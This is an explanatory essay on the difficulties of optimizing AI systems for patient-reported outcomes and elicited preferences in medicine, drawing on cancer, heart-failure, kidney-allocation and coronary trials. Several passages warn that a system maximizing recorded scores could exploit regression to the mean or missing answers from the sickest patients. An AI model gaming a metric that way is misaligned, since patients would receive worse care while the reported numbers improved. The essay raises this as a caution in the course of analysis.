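Measurement error can mislead a system that acts on one patient's score. Suppose a patient scores 30 and the average in her group is 60. Part of that gap is probably chance. If the score's reliability is 0.85, the best estimate of her true score is 60 − 0.85 × 30, or 34.5. If the reliability is 0.33, the best estimate is about 50. Her next score will therefore tend to be higher even if nobody does anything, by 4 or 5 points in the first case and by about 20 in the second. A system that changed the treatment after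 every low score, and received the rise that followed as a reward, would learn that changing treatment works even if the changes had no effect.

A comparison group protects against this mistake. Asking patients again before acting also helps, because the average of four scores from the same week has half the error of a single score if the errors are independent.

### Patients whose standards change

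Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. After a year of illness, a person may describe a day as "a little" tiring when they would once have found it exhausting. Researchers call this change in a person's internal standard "response shift", a term they also use for changes in what a person values and in what "quality of life" means to them.

Researchers often test patient reports by asking patients after treatment how they were before it. If the answer differs from the rating patients gave at the time, researchers attribute the gap to response shift. Carolyn Schwartz and colleagues found in a 2006 meta-analysis that these effects were mostly small, with the largest for fatigue and global quality of life. The direction varied between studies, so a developer could not correct for response shift by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

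The test's reliance on memory is a weakness. In interviews by Cocks and colleagues, 38 of 104 patients had not limited their answers to the past week, although most of the questions specify that period. In its 2025 guidance, the FDA asks developers to show that recall errors do not affect a measure's scores too much.

A system rewarded for higher scores cannot distinguish a patient who has recovered from one who has got used to being ill. Someone who has adapted may really be living better, in which case the higher score is accurate as a report of wellbeing and misleading only as evidence about the treatment. Randomized trials largely avoid this problem if patients in both groups adapt to a similar degree, but a system that learns from ordinary medical records by comparing patients before and after treatment does not.

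Standards may also differ between people who have never been ill. In general-population surveys with the QLQ-C30, Austrian and Dutch respondents reported consistently better health than British and Polish ones. The scores can't show how much of that gap comes from differences in health and how much from different ideas of what counts as "a little" pain. A hospital system that gave extra help to the lowest scorers would be assuming that the whole gap came from differences in health.

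### Patients who do not answer

*What's missing in patient-reported outcome reporting?* (Krepper, Hubel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 222 cancer trials. On average, 91% of patients completed the questionnaire at the start and 82% at the first follow-up. Only 40 trials reported why answers were missing. Of those, 24 mentioned administrative errors and 21 mentioned patients who were too sick or otherwise unable to answer. The review covered only trials that reported something about completion, so cancer trials in general may do worse.

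If 80 of 100 hypothetical patients would score 70 and the 20 sickest would score 30, the true average would be 62. If the sickest 20 don't answer, the recorded average is 70. A system that maximized the recorded average would therefore gain 8 points when they didn't answer. It could even favour a treatment that left weak patients too ill to fill in a form, since it would get the same reward as if they had recovered and scored 70.

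Many trials also stop collecting patients' reports long before the patients die. *Patient Experience Captured by Quality-of-Life Measurement in Oncology Clinical Trials* (Haslam, Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2020) examined 74 trials in advanced or incurable cancer that reported on quality of life. Sixty-six of them measured it during treatment, 22 when the cancer progressed, and one until death. A system trained on these trials would have data on how patients felt on a drug but very little on their last months, and those months might matter a great deal to the woman deciding between hospital and home.

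SISAQOL-IMI recommends that trials report two rates at each assessment. Suppose a trial started with 100 patients, 20 have died, and 72 of the 80 survivors answered. If all 80 were due to answer, the completion rate is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The available data rate is based on everyone who started, so it is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Someone who saw only the completion rate would not learn that a fifth of the patients had no score because they had died. The consortium advises against leaving out patients with missing scores or filling each gap with a single guess. It suggests considering multiple imputation, in which analysts fill each gap several times with different plausible values so that the final result reflects their uncertainty.

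Deaths have to be handled separately, because a dead patient has no score to recover. Suppose that after a year, 90 of 100 patients on one treatment are alive with an average score of 55, and 70 of 100 on another are alive with an average of 65. The second treatment is ahead by 10 points if analysts count only the living, but the first is ahead by 49.5 to 45.5 if they count each death as a score of 0. Analysts can also estimate what the dead would have scored if they had lived, or compare the treatments only among the kind of patient who would have survived on either one.

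For randomized trials, Amdal and colleagues ask researchers to define one of these four methods in advance, justify it and make sure it fits the question, but they don't favor any of the four. For trials without a comparison group that are meant to describe how patients feel over time, they generally prefer scores from living patients, reported with the proportion still alive. They also warn that some common statistical models fill in scores after death without the analyst asking for them.

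Anyone who builds an objective from patient reports also has to choose a score for death. Using 0 determines how bad a living patient's score must be before death counts as no worse, so it is more than a technical convenience. The consortium's experts could agree on good practice for analysing scores, but their agreement does not show where patients would set that threshold. At the consortium's consensus meetings, four to six of the roughly 80 people were patient representatives.

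### Clinicians' grades and readings of scans

An AI system could be optimized for professional judgement instead of patients' self-reports, which may seem too subjective. Clinicians in cancer trials already grade side effects from mild to fatal, using a standard list called the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data* (Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which clinicians underestimated how severe symptoms were and missed up to half of those that patients reported.

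Their own trial tested whether patients' reports helped clinicians agree with each other. It took place in 11 hospitals in ten countries, and the analysis covered 1,013 patients. All answered the QLQ-C30 and some extra EORTC questions. Two clinicians then independently graded 17 side effects in each patient on the same day. For a random half of the patients, the clinicians saw the patient's answers next to the grading form, with red bars marking scores above a threshold.

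Clinicians who saw the patients' answers agreed with each other significantly better on 13 of the 17 side effects. The largest gain was for memory problems, where reliability rose from 0.47 to 0.64. Agreement did not change significantly for fatigue, pain or nerve damage, and it fell from 0.76 to 0.69 for diarrhoea. Wintner and colleagues suggest that clinicians can already grade diarrhoea fairly objectively by counting bowel movements, and that the patients' answers added information that clinicians interpreted differently.

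Better agreement doesn't prove better accuracy, because two clinicians who copy the same red bar will agree whether or not it is right. For memory problems, the proportion of patients given identical grades barely changed (72% when clinicians didn't see the patients' answers and 73% when they did), but clinicians had fewer large disagreements and noticed more problems. Both clinicians recorded the same grade, mild or worse, in 17% of patients without the answers and 27% with them. If the patient is the best judge of her own memory problems, copying her answer is an improvement, but then an AI system could use the answer directly.

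The table compares the reliability of patients' answers in the study by Hjermstad and colleagues with that of clinicians' grades in the trial by Wintner and colleagues.

| Symptom | Patients' answers, four days apart | Clinicians' grades without patients' answers | Clinicians' grades with patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Pain | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Memory and concentration | 0.82 (one scale) | 0.47 and 0.48 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
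| Nausea and vomiting | 0.63 (one scale) | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The comparison is rough because one study asked the same person twice and the other asked two people once, and the studies covered different patients and used slightly different statistics. Patients' answers were much more reliable than clinicians' grades for fatigue, memory and concentration, which other people can't see, but no more reliable for nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea. The clinicians' figures are also higher than they would be for a single grade, which is often all a medical record contains, because they describe the average of two clinicians' grades. By the standard formula, a single clinician's grade without the patient's answers would have a reliability of about 0.30 for memory problems and 0.67 for pain.

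Measurements of tumours on scans also vary, though they look more reliable than patient reports. In 2003 Jeremy Erasmus and colleagues had five radiologists measure 40 lung tumours and then measure them again on the same scans about a week later. Because the scans were the same, any apparent growth was measurement error. Under the usual rule, which is based on a tumour's longest diameter, about 30% of the tumours would have been classified as progressing if one radiologist's reading was compared with another's, and about 10% if both readings came from the same radiologist. Progression-free survival, a common endpoint in cancer trials, depends on such measurements.

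The objection that patient reports are subjective is fair when the alternative is overall survival, because death is an objective endpoint. It gives a developer much less reason to prefer a clinician's fatigue grade, or a difference of a few millimetres on a scan, to the patient's own answer about how tired she is.

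## Experiments that ask people to trade one outcome for another

To find out how much life a patient would give up to be less tired, researchers have to make her choose between longer life and less fatigue, at least hypothetically. Procedures that do this are called elicitation, and most produce a number that an AI system could use as a weight. That number depends on how the researchers ask as well as on the patient.

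### Ratings, gambles and years of life

A health-state utility is a number that measures how good a state of health is, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Suppose an interviewer wants to measure the utility of life on treatment A, with its nausea, exhaustion and hospital stays.

The quickest way to measure how a patient values a health state is a rating scale. The interviewer shows her a line and says, "0 is being dead and 100 is full health. Where would you put this state?" A mark at 60 becomes a utility of 0.6. The patient gives up nothing by answering, so she can put a state at 60 and still refuse to lose a week of life to escape it.

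In a standard gamble, she has to accept a risk. The interviewer says, "You will stay in this state for the rest of your life unless you take a treatment. It has a 90% chance of restoring full health and a 10% chance of killing you at once. Would you take it?" If she says yes, the interviewer makes the odds worse, and if she says no, better, until she can't decide. If that happens when the chance of full health is *p*, the utility of her state is *p*, because the gamble is worth

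*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

In a time trade-off, she gives up years instead. The interviewer asks, "Would you rather live 10 years in this state and then die, or 7 years in full health and then die?" and changes the 7 until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens at *x* healthy years, then 10 × utility = *x* × 1, and the state's utility is *x*/10.

Both formulas rely on assumptions that are false for many people. The standard gamble assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who dreads even a small risk of sudden death will refuse gambles until *p* is very high, so the formula will overstate the utility of her state. The time trade-off assumes that every year counts equally. Suppose a patient counts each of the next five years fully and each later year half. Ten healthy years are worth 7.5 to her, and ten years in a state with a true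 utility of 0.8 are worth 6. Seven healthy years are also worth 6 to her, so the interviewer records a utility of 0.7.

Some people consider certain states worse than being dead, and researchers have adapted both methods to record utilities below 0. In the British values for the EQ-5D questionnaire, which came from time trade-offs with about 3,000 members of the public in the 1990s, the worst state has a utility of −0.594. An analyst who gives dead patients the lowest score on a questionnaire assumes that no state is worse than being dead.

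### How the method can decide the answer

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by the utility of the health state the person lives it in. In an invented example, one treatment gives 5 years and another gives 4 years in a better state, and researchers measure the utilities in two ways.

| Method | 5 years in the worse state | 4 years in the better state | More QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
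| Time trade-off | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | The shorter life |
| Standard gamble | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | The longer life |

The same patient could have given all four answers. The shorter life is the better choice whenever the utility of the worse state is less than four fifths of the utility of the better one. That ratio is three quarters by the time trade-off and about nine tenths by the standard gamble, so only the time trade-off favors the shorter life.

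Standard gambles tend to give higher utilities than time trade-offs, and rating scales usually give the lowest. Since utilities can't go above 1, a method that raises them usually has more room to raise the low ones. This makes poor health look closer to good health, which favours whichever treatment gives more time. A developer who built an objective from standard-gamble values would probably, without intending to, get a system more likely to favour prolonging life than one built from time trade-offs.

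### Choosing between invented treatments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between two invented treatments, then do the same with other pairs, often about a dozen times. They don't have to find a point of indifference. The woman with advanced cancer might read, "Treatment 1: you live 24 months, with severe nausea and frequent hospital stays. Treatment 2: you live 18 months, with mild nausea, at home. Which would you choose?"

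Analysts then fit a model that gives each treatment a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one over the other, using the same formula as a chatbot's reward model. Here the score is a sum of weights for the treatment's features, so the analysts can see where it comes from. Suppose the weights are 0.10 for each month of life, −0.60 for severe instead of mild nausea and −0.30 for frequent hospital stays. Dividing one weight by another gives a trade-off rate. Avoiding severe nausea is worth 0.60/0.10, or 6 months of life, and avoiding frequent hospital stays is worth 3 months. Treatment 1 gains 0.6 from its six extra months and loses 0.9 from nausea and hospital stays, so treatment 2 scores 0.3 higher, and the model predicts that people will choose it about 57% of the time.

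If respondents had answered more carelessly, all the weights would have shrunk roughly in proportion. The predicted split would be closer to even, but avoiding nausea would still be worth about 6 months. Averaging across people is more of a problem. If half the patients would give up a year to avoid nausea and the other half would give up nothing, the average of 6 months would not match any patient's preference.

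Best-worst scaling is easier still. Respondents see a short list, such as nausea, tiredness, hospital stays and hair loss, and pick the item that matters most to them and the one that matters least. The lists change from question to question. If nausea appears 60 times, and respondents pick it as most important 30 times and least important 6 times, its score is (30 − 6)/60 = 0.4. The score ranks nausea against the other items but doesn't show how many months of life anyone would give up to avoid it, unless length of life is also an item.

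For a single patient with a single decision, an interviewer can measure the trade-off directly with the threshold technique. The woman first chooses between 24 months on A and 18 on B, and the interviewer shortens the time on B until she switches to A. If she switches at about 14.5 months, a month on A is worth 14.5/24, or about 0.60, of a month on B. A would be the better choice only if that value were above 18/24, or 0.75, so B is better for her.

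### Lung cancer and the risk of dying now

In one of the best-known early uses of a gamble, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered these patients a better chance of living five years than radiation did, but some would die from the operation. The researchers found the patients "quite averse" to risking immediate death. They combined these attitudes with survival data and concluded that radiation was the better plan for several of the patients.

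*The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (Bursztajn and Hamm, 1982) describes the procedure, in which patients considered gambles with a 50% chance of dying immediately and their answers produced a curve showing how much each length of life was worth to them. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reprints survival figures from one of McNeil's later experiments that illustrate how such a curve can favour the treatment with fewer long-term survivors.

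| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Die later in the first year | 22 | 23 |
| Die between one and five years | 34 | 55 |
| Live longer than five years | 34 | 22 |

If dying during treatment has a value of 0 and living past five years has a value of 1, an invented patient who gives 0.2 to dying later in the first year and 0.5 to dying between one and five years should choose surgery, which scores 55.4 against 54.1 for radiation. Another invented patient, who gives them 0.4 and 0.7, should choose radiation, which scores 69.7 against 66.6 for surgery. He values the next few years nearly as much as all the years after them and doesn't want to risk losing them by dying in surgery. A system that maximized five-year survival would choose surgery for both men. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected to that measure, and to life expectancy, because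 neither takes patient preferences into account.

Bursztajn and Hamm thought the demonstration important but had doubts about the gamble. A patient who believes that suicide is wrong might refuse any gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death, and would then look more afraid of risk than she is. Another might consider death during an operation quick and dignified, but he can't express that when the choices differ only in length of life. They also suspected that a chance of dying in a week would give a different curve from a chance of dying immediately.

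In a study of cancer of the larynx, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) changed the gamble so that the bad outcome was death in a few months. The choice was between surgery and radiation, which had lower survival (30 to 40% at three years) but left patients with normal or nearly normal speech. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 executives. By their analysis, about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

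That is only about seven people, none of whom had cancer or had lost their voice, so the percentage could easily be quite different among patients. But even if it were half as large, an AI optimized only for survival would make the wrong choice for one patient in ten, judged by that patient's own values.

### The wording of the survival figures

McNeil's most famous experiment tested whether people choose differently when they hear the same facts in different words. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some heard how many of 100 people would have died by each point in time, and others heard how many would still be alive. Macchi and Zulato report that 75% chose surgery when they heard about survival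 and 58% when they heard about deaths. The wording affected physicians as well as patients and students. Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments and when they gave life expectancies instead of probabilities.

Macchi and Zulato suspected that people in the deaths group had misunderstood the figures. That would be a simpler explanation for this result than the one it seems to support, that people have no settled view about a choice between life and death. The group heard that 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before, but a listener might add them up and get 108 deaths out of 100 patients.

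They first repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students and found an even bigger gap, with 81.3% choosing surgery after hearing about survival and 20.0% after hearing about deaths. The wording also affected medical and statistics students, and some participants remarked that the numbers added up to more than 100. With another 180 students, they compared the original wording with a version in which 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years.

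| Students who chose surgery | Told about survival | Told about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| Clearer wording | 73.3% | 71.1% |

The effect had almost disappeared. In a third experiment, 430 people heard only about deaths. They chose surgery 17.0% of the time with the original wording, 68.5% with the "more" wording and 59.1% when the deaths were listed for separate periods. About half the people who read the original wording thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about a tenth of the others. Many of those who chose radiation said they did so because it was better in the long term, when it was worse.

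Their participants were students and people recruited online, and an earlier experiment by other researchers had found a wording effect even with separate periods. Still, this is good evidence that much of the famous effect came from a misunderstanding that clearer numbers can correct. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found that preferences could also change with the amount of survival data people saw.

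Wording may have less influence on real treatment decisions. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied 100 decisions about further treatment for breast cancer and found no significant association between the framing of outcomes and the treatment patients chose. But the study did not assign the wording at random, so doctors may have fitted it to the patient. Real patients also talk to their doctor and family before deciding, while survey respondents usually get one description and a few minutes to answer. An AI system that collects preferences through a screen is more like the survey.

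### Patients who refuse to trade

Heart failure leaves many people breathless and exhausted for years, so researchers have asked patients how much of their remaining time they would give up to feel better. In 2008 Lynne Stevenson and colleagues reported on 287 people who had been in hospital with advanced heart failure. Half would have given up no more than three months, but the answers clustered at two extremes, with many patients willing to give up almost nothing and others most of the time they had left. After leaving hospital, 98 of the 145 who were willing to trade at first wanted to keep more of their time, especially if their symptoms had improved.

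In 2012 Hans-Peter Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues reported on older outpatients with the same disease. At the start, 74% would not give up any survival time to live without symptoms, and a year later 85% would not.

The time trade-off formula gives a breathless patient who refuses to give up any time a utility of 1, the same as someone in full health. Taken literally, that score means that curing her breathlessness would add no QALYs, so a system that maximized QALYs would have no reason to treat it. Yet she would presumably like to breathe more easily if she didn't have to give up any time for it. The score is a poor description of her health whatever her reason for refusing, which might be that time matters far more to her than comfort, that she has religious objections to the question, or that she found it upsetting.

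These patients' changes of mind are not necessarily errors either, since it is reasonable to want more time after recovering from a crisis. But a hospital that recorded a patient's trade-off on her worst day and let software use it for the next year might well act against her wishes.

### How closely repeated answers agree

Utilities usually have lower test-retest reliability than the better questionnaire scales. In the 1970s George Torrance, who helped develop the time trade-off, retested people after a year and found correlations of about 0.49 for a rating scale, 0.53 for the standard gamble and 0.62 for the time trade-off. Some of them had probably changed their minds for good reasons. When the British researchers repeated their time trade-offs after about ten weeks, reliability was around 0.7.

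If utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, a reliability of 0.7 means that a single answer has a 95% margin of error of about 0.27 either way. A patient who answers 0.70 could plausibly have a true value anywhere from 0.43 to 0.97. A single answer near the tipping point of three quarters therefore can't settle the woman's choice between A and B. The average across a few hundred patients would be precise enough, but it would only describe the group.

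Utilities also depend on who is asked. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance reported that members of the public gave life on kidney dialysis a utility of about 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Ten years on dialysis would therefore be worth 3.9 QALYs using the public's value and 5.6 using the patients'. Patients may have adapted to dialysis, or the public may think only of the treatment and overlook the rest of the day. Larger surveys would not close this gap, because it is a difference between the groups rather than sampling noise. Choosing between the two values requires an argument about whose should count.

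### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers who want AI systems to reflect people's moral views often use choice experiments, usually asking each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give the same answers on another day. Participants chose "which of two patients should receive the kidney when only one is available". They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and features in a different order.

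In the larger of two studies, which analysed 52 people, one repeated pair looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

About 63% of all answers favoured patient A. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice, so the lowest possible figure is 50%. Stability averaged 85.8% for this pair, and 86.4% and 87.9% for two other controversial pairs. It was at least 99% for three pairs with an obvious answer. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

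An instability of 14% means that two surveys of the same person will disagree more than 14% of the time. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two separate days with a probability of 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They also changed more often when the model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. That is fairly reassuring for somebody choosing her own treatment, because if she keeps switching between two treatments that are almost equally good for her, neither choice is a serious mistake. It is less reassuring for kidney allocation, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, because the choice matters to the two patients even though the person answering may be indifferent. They add that close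 calls are the most informative questions for a model of someone's priorities, so a developer can't leave them out.

They also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, hardly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. This comparison slightly understates how consistent the participants were, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so had more data. Models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed on 88.6%, so the modelling can produce around 11 points of disagreement even when the answers are perfectly consistent.

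Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed this up with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6 to 20% of answers to a repeated pair went against a person's usual choice, with more changes on the harder pairs. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. For most training sessions, the models also became less accurate over time.

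The participants were all lay people deciding about imaginary strangers. Patients choosing for themselves have more reason to think hard but also to be frightened, and the kidney studies can't show which affects their choices more.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

If a person has a settled preference but sometimes slips, asking again helps. Suppose she gives her considered answer 86% of the time and her slips are independent. The majority of three answers will match her considered answer about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. Averaging also helps with utilities, as it does with questionnaire scores.

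But the psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often have no ready-made value for an unfamiliar outcome and construct one while answering, so the question helps determine the value. Bursztajn and Hamm cite experiments in which people's choices between two options systematically contradicted the numbers they gave when valuing each one directly. Repeating the questions would not reveal whether the choices or the numbers reflected people's real preferences.

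A developer can separate random error from systematic error by repeating each method and comparing the methods. Suppose a patient answers four time trade-offs with 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, and four standard gambles with 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. The scatter within each set is random error, and asking more questions would reduce its effect on the average. But the averages would stay near 0.6 and 0.8, a gap large enough to reverse a choice between living longer and living better. Larger samples don't correct misunderstandings either. Giving McNeil's original wording to a thousand more people would only have produced a more precise estimate of how many misread it.

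Change over time is harder to classify. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their more consistent participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. A developer should trust the early answers if these participants were tired, but the later ones if they had worked out what they cared about. Averaging would be wrong in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend also collecting people's reasons. The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) did this by starting with an open-ended question about which features of a patient should and should not count, then moving on to pairs of patients.

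Bursztajn and Hamm recommend using several methods and don't think disagreement between them invalidates the approach. They suggest that a supportive conversation, in which fear has less influence, would bring out a patient's more considered values. For the patient with averages of 0.6 and 0.8, a doctor could show her that her answers favor different treatments and ask her to think it over. Her decision would still be partly constructed, but she would construct it herself, knowing about the conflict. Software that averaged the two figures to 0.7 without telling her would hide that conflict.

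### The draft international standard

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together, endorsed its draft E22 guideline in November 2025. FDA published the draft in the United States as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. The expected adoption date is December 2026 in *ICH E22 Update on draft Technical Document; from public consultation to finalisation* (Pignatti, February 2026), but 2027 in *ICH E22*, an announcement from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

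The draft lists discrete choice experiments, best-worst scaling, the threshold technique and swing weighting, in which people judge how much they value improving each feature from its worst level to its best. It lets researchers choose the method but expects them to justify their choice. They should fix the design and analysis in advance, involve patients in choosing the features, and test the survey on a small group first. The levels should cover the results researchers expect in clinical trials, and the draft advises against extrapolating beyond them. For example, weights from choices between 18 and 24 months of life would be a poor guide to a treatment that gives five years.

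Several recommendations address the problems in McNeil's experiment. Researchers should check for wording that presents a change as a loss or a gain, reference values that pull answers towards them, and question order effects. They can add comprehension questions, and a choice in which one option is plainly worse, to see whether people are paying attention. They can also check for respondents who rush, ignore a feature throughout or are AI-generated.

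The draft warns that most of these checks can't definitively identify answers that researchers should remove. Someone who seems to ignore nausea may be inattentive, or may really not mind it. Researchers who remove answers should also report the results with those answers included, for comparison. This is a sensible rule for training data too, since a developer who deletes every odd answer may be deleting the patients with unusual values. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E22 Guideline* (2026) includes a request from the drug industry's European federation for clear thresholds that define when a participant's data are too poor to use.

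ISPOR notes that there are few concrete examples of drug decisions in which regulators acknowledged a role for preference evidence. Pignatti describes an experiment in which staff at regulatory agencies rated the balance of benefit and risk for imaginary treatments from 0 to 10. Adding a favourable preference study raised the average rating from 4.5 to 6.1 for a skin treatment, but only from 5.5 to 5.7 for a cancer treatment. Pignatti also reports a 2025 survey in which the barriers to using preference studies included data quality, the lack of a standard method and change over time.

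The draft contains little about that last barrier. It recommends checking for inconsistent answers from the same participant, but it doesn't call for repeating the questions on a later day, as Boerstler and colleagues did. In the published comments, a network of leukaemia patient groups objected that the draft treats preferences as relatively static, although priorities can shift dramatically during a long illness. Another commenter proposed that studies should examine, where clinically relevant, whether preferences vary with time or context.

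## Randomized trials where patient reports and traditional endpoints disagree

How a patient weighs length of life against quality of life affects her treatment only if no single option is best for both. If the treatment that kept people alive longest also always left them feeling best, a developer could optimize an AI for survival without asking patients anything. Cancer trials are a good way to check whether it does, since many record survival, tumour growth and patient reports in the same people.

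### How often the results diverge

Alexander Sherry and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center reviewed 791 phase 3 cancer trials, the large trials that usually determine whether a treatment enters practice. Kokolus (2025), in *Oncology Clinical Trial Endpoints*, reports that 28% of the trials improved overall survival, 11% improved global quality of life and 6% improved both.

These figures probably exaggerate the conflict, because only 34% of the trials, about 270, analyzed global quality of life. Roughly 87 of those, or a third, found an improvement. MedPath's *Phase 3 Oncology Trials Rarely Demonstrate Meaningful Survival and Quality of Life* reports that 48 trials improved both survival and quality of life. More than half of the trials that improved quality of life therefore also improved survival, about twice the rate among all 791 trials. Selective publication may account for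 some of the overlap, since teams whose trials failed on the main endpoint may be less likely to publish their other results. In 82% of the quality-of-life analyses, researchers also didn't adjust for patients' starting scores, which makes real effects harder to detect.

In 63% of the trials, the primary endpoint was a substitute for survival or quality of life, such as progression-free survival, the time until a cancer measurably grows or the patient dies. Of the trials in which a substitute improved, survival also improved in 43% and quality of life in 15%.

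Two smaller reviews compared the outcomes more closely and seem to contradict each other. Samuel and colleagues (2022) examined 45 trials of drugs for advanced cancer, all published in 2019. The ASCO Post summarizes their results in *Study Examines Quality-of-Life Outcomes Among Patients Participating in Phase III Randomized Trials*. *Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* (Servetto, Di Maio and colleagues, 2023) examined 81 trials in non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, after it had spread. The table shows in how many trials the treatment improved global quality of life, grouped by what else it improved.

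| Result of the trial | Samuel's 45 trials | Servetto's 81 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Survival improved | 7 of 17 (41%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| No recorded improvement in survival | 4 of 28 (14%) | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| Progression-free survival improved | 6 of 23 (26%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| No recorded improvement in progression-free survival | 5 of 22 (23%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |

Samuel and colleagues found a significant link between quality of life and overall survival (p = 0.04) but none with progression-free survival. Servetto and colleagues found a significant link with progression-free survival (p = 0.047) but none with overall survival (p = 0.37). In both reviews, though, quality of life improved more often in trials that improved overall survival. The link in Samuel's review would not have been significant if just one of its seven trials had failed to improve survival. Both reviews are compatible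 with a modest link between quality of life and overall survival, and neither is strong evidence against one.

The type of drug seems to matter more. Some lung cancers depend on a faulty EGFR or ALK protein, and drugs that block these proteins can work very well. In 15 of the 25 trials where such drugs delayed progression, they also improved quality of life. They did not improve it in any of the seven trials where they failed to delay progression. Servetto and colleagues found no such link for chemotherapy or immunotherapy. They note that patients often tolerate the targeted drugs better than chemotherapy, so some of the improvement may have come from milder side effects rather than slower tumour growth.

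These reviews all sorted trials into successes and failures, but *Evaluating Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate Outcome for Health-Related Quality of Life* (Kovic, Jin and colleagues, 2018) compared the sizes of the effects in 38 trials with 13,979 patients. For each extra month of progression-free survival, the monthly change in global quality of life was better by 0.12 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.52). The average treatment delayed progression by 1.9 months, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 points over half a year. At the top of the confidence interval, the gain would be about 6 points, enough for some patients to notice. The analysis doesn't support assuming that slower tumor growth makes people feel better, but it doesn't rule that out.

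### Angina relief without a clear gain in survival

The ISCHEMIA heart trial is a good place to start examining why patient reports and traditional endpoints differ, because the investigators measured both carefully. They recruited 5,179 people with stable coronary disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply, often causing chest pain (angina). All the patients received medicines. The investigators randomly assigned half of them to also have their arteries examined and then, where feasible, receive a stent or bypass surgery. The other half had these procedures only if medicines failed.

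Maron, Hochman and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease*, reported 145 deaths with the invasive strategy and 144 with the conservative one over a median of 3.2 years. The primary endpoint combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and certain hospital admissions. At six months, 5.3% of the invasive group and 3.4% of the conservative group had had one of these events. By five years the figures were 16.4% and 18.2%, and the difference was no longer statistically clear. Even this hard endpoint involved some judgement, because the result depended on how the investigators defined a heart attack. A definition with lower blood-test thresholds counted more heart attacks caused by the procedures themselves.

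Longer follow-up still shows no significant difference in survival between the invasive strategy and starting with medicines, according to *Long-Term Survival After Initial Invasive or Conservative Management of Stable Coronary Disease* (Hochman, Anthopolos and Reynolds, 2026). The estimated 11-year death rates were 25.8% with the invasive strategy and 26.9% with medicines first (EconoTimes, *Study Finds No Significant Long-Term Survival Difference in Stable Coronary Disease*, 2026). COURAGE, an older trial of stents, has now followed veterans for up to 25 years and found no reduction in deaths or heart attacks, according to *No clinical benefit for PCI in stable coronary artery disease* (Swain, 2026).

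Patients' reports did differ. In *Health-Status Outcomes with Invasive or Conservative Care in Coronary Disease*, Spertus, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured them with the Seattle Angina Questionnaire, which combines angina, physical limits and quality of life into a score from 0 to 100. The table shows how many more points patients gained with the invasive strategy than without it.

| Angina before the trial | Share of patients | Extra gain at 3 months | Extra gain at 3 years |
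|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 20% | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Several times a month | 44% | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| None in the past month | 35% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| All patients | 100% | 4.1 | 2.9 |

An AI system that maximized survival on these data would rate the two strategies almost equally, even for a patient with daily chest pain. A system that maximized the average angina score would recommend procedures to everyone, including the third of patients who had no angina and would still face the early risk. A system that predicted the score separately for each patient would avoid that mistake.

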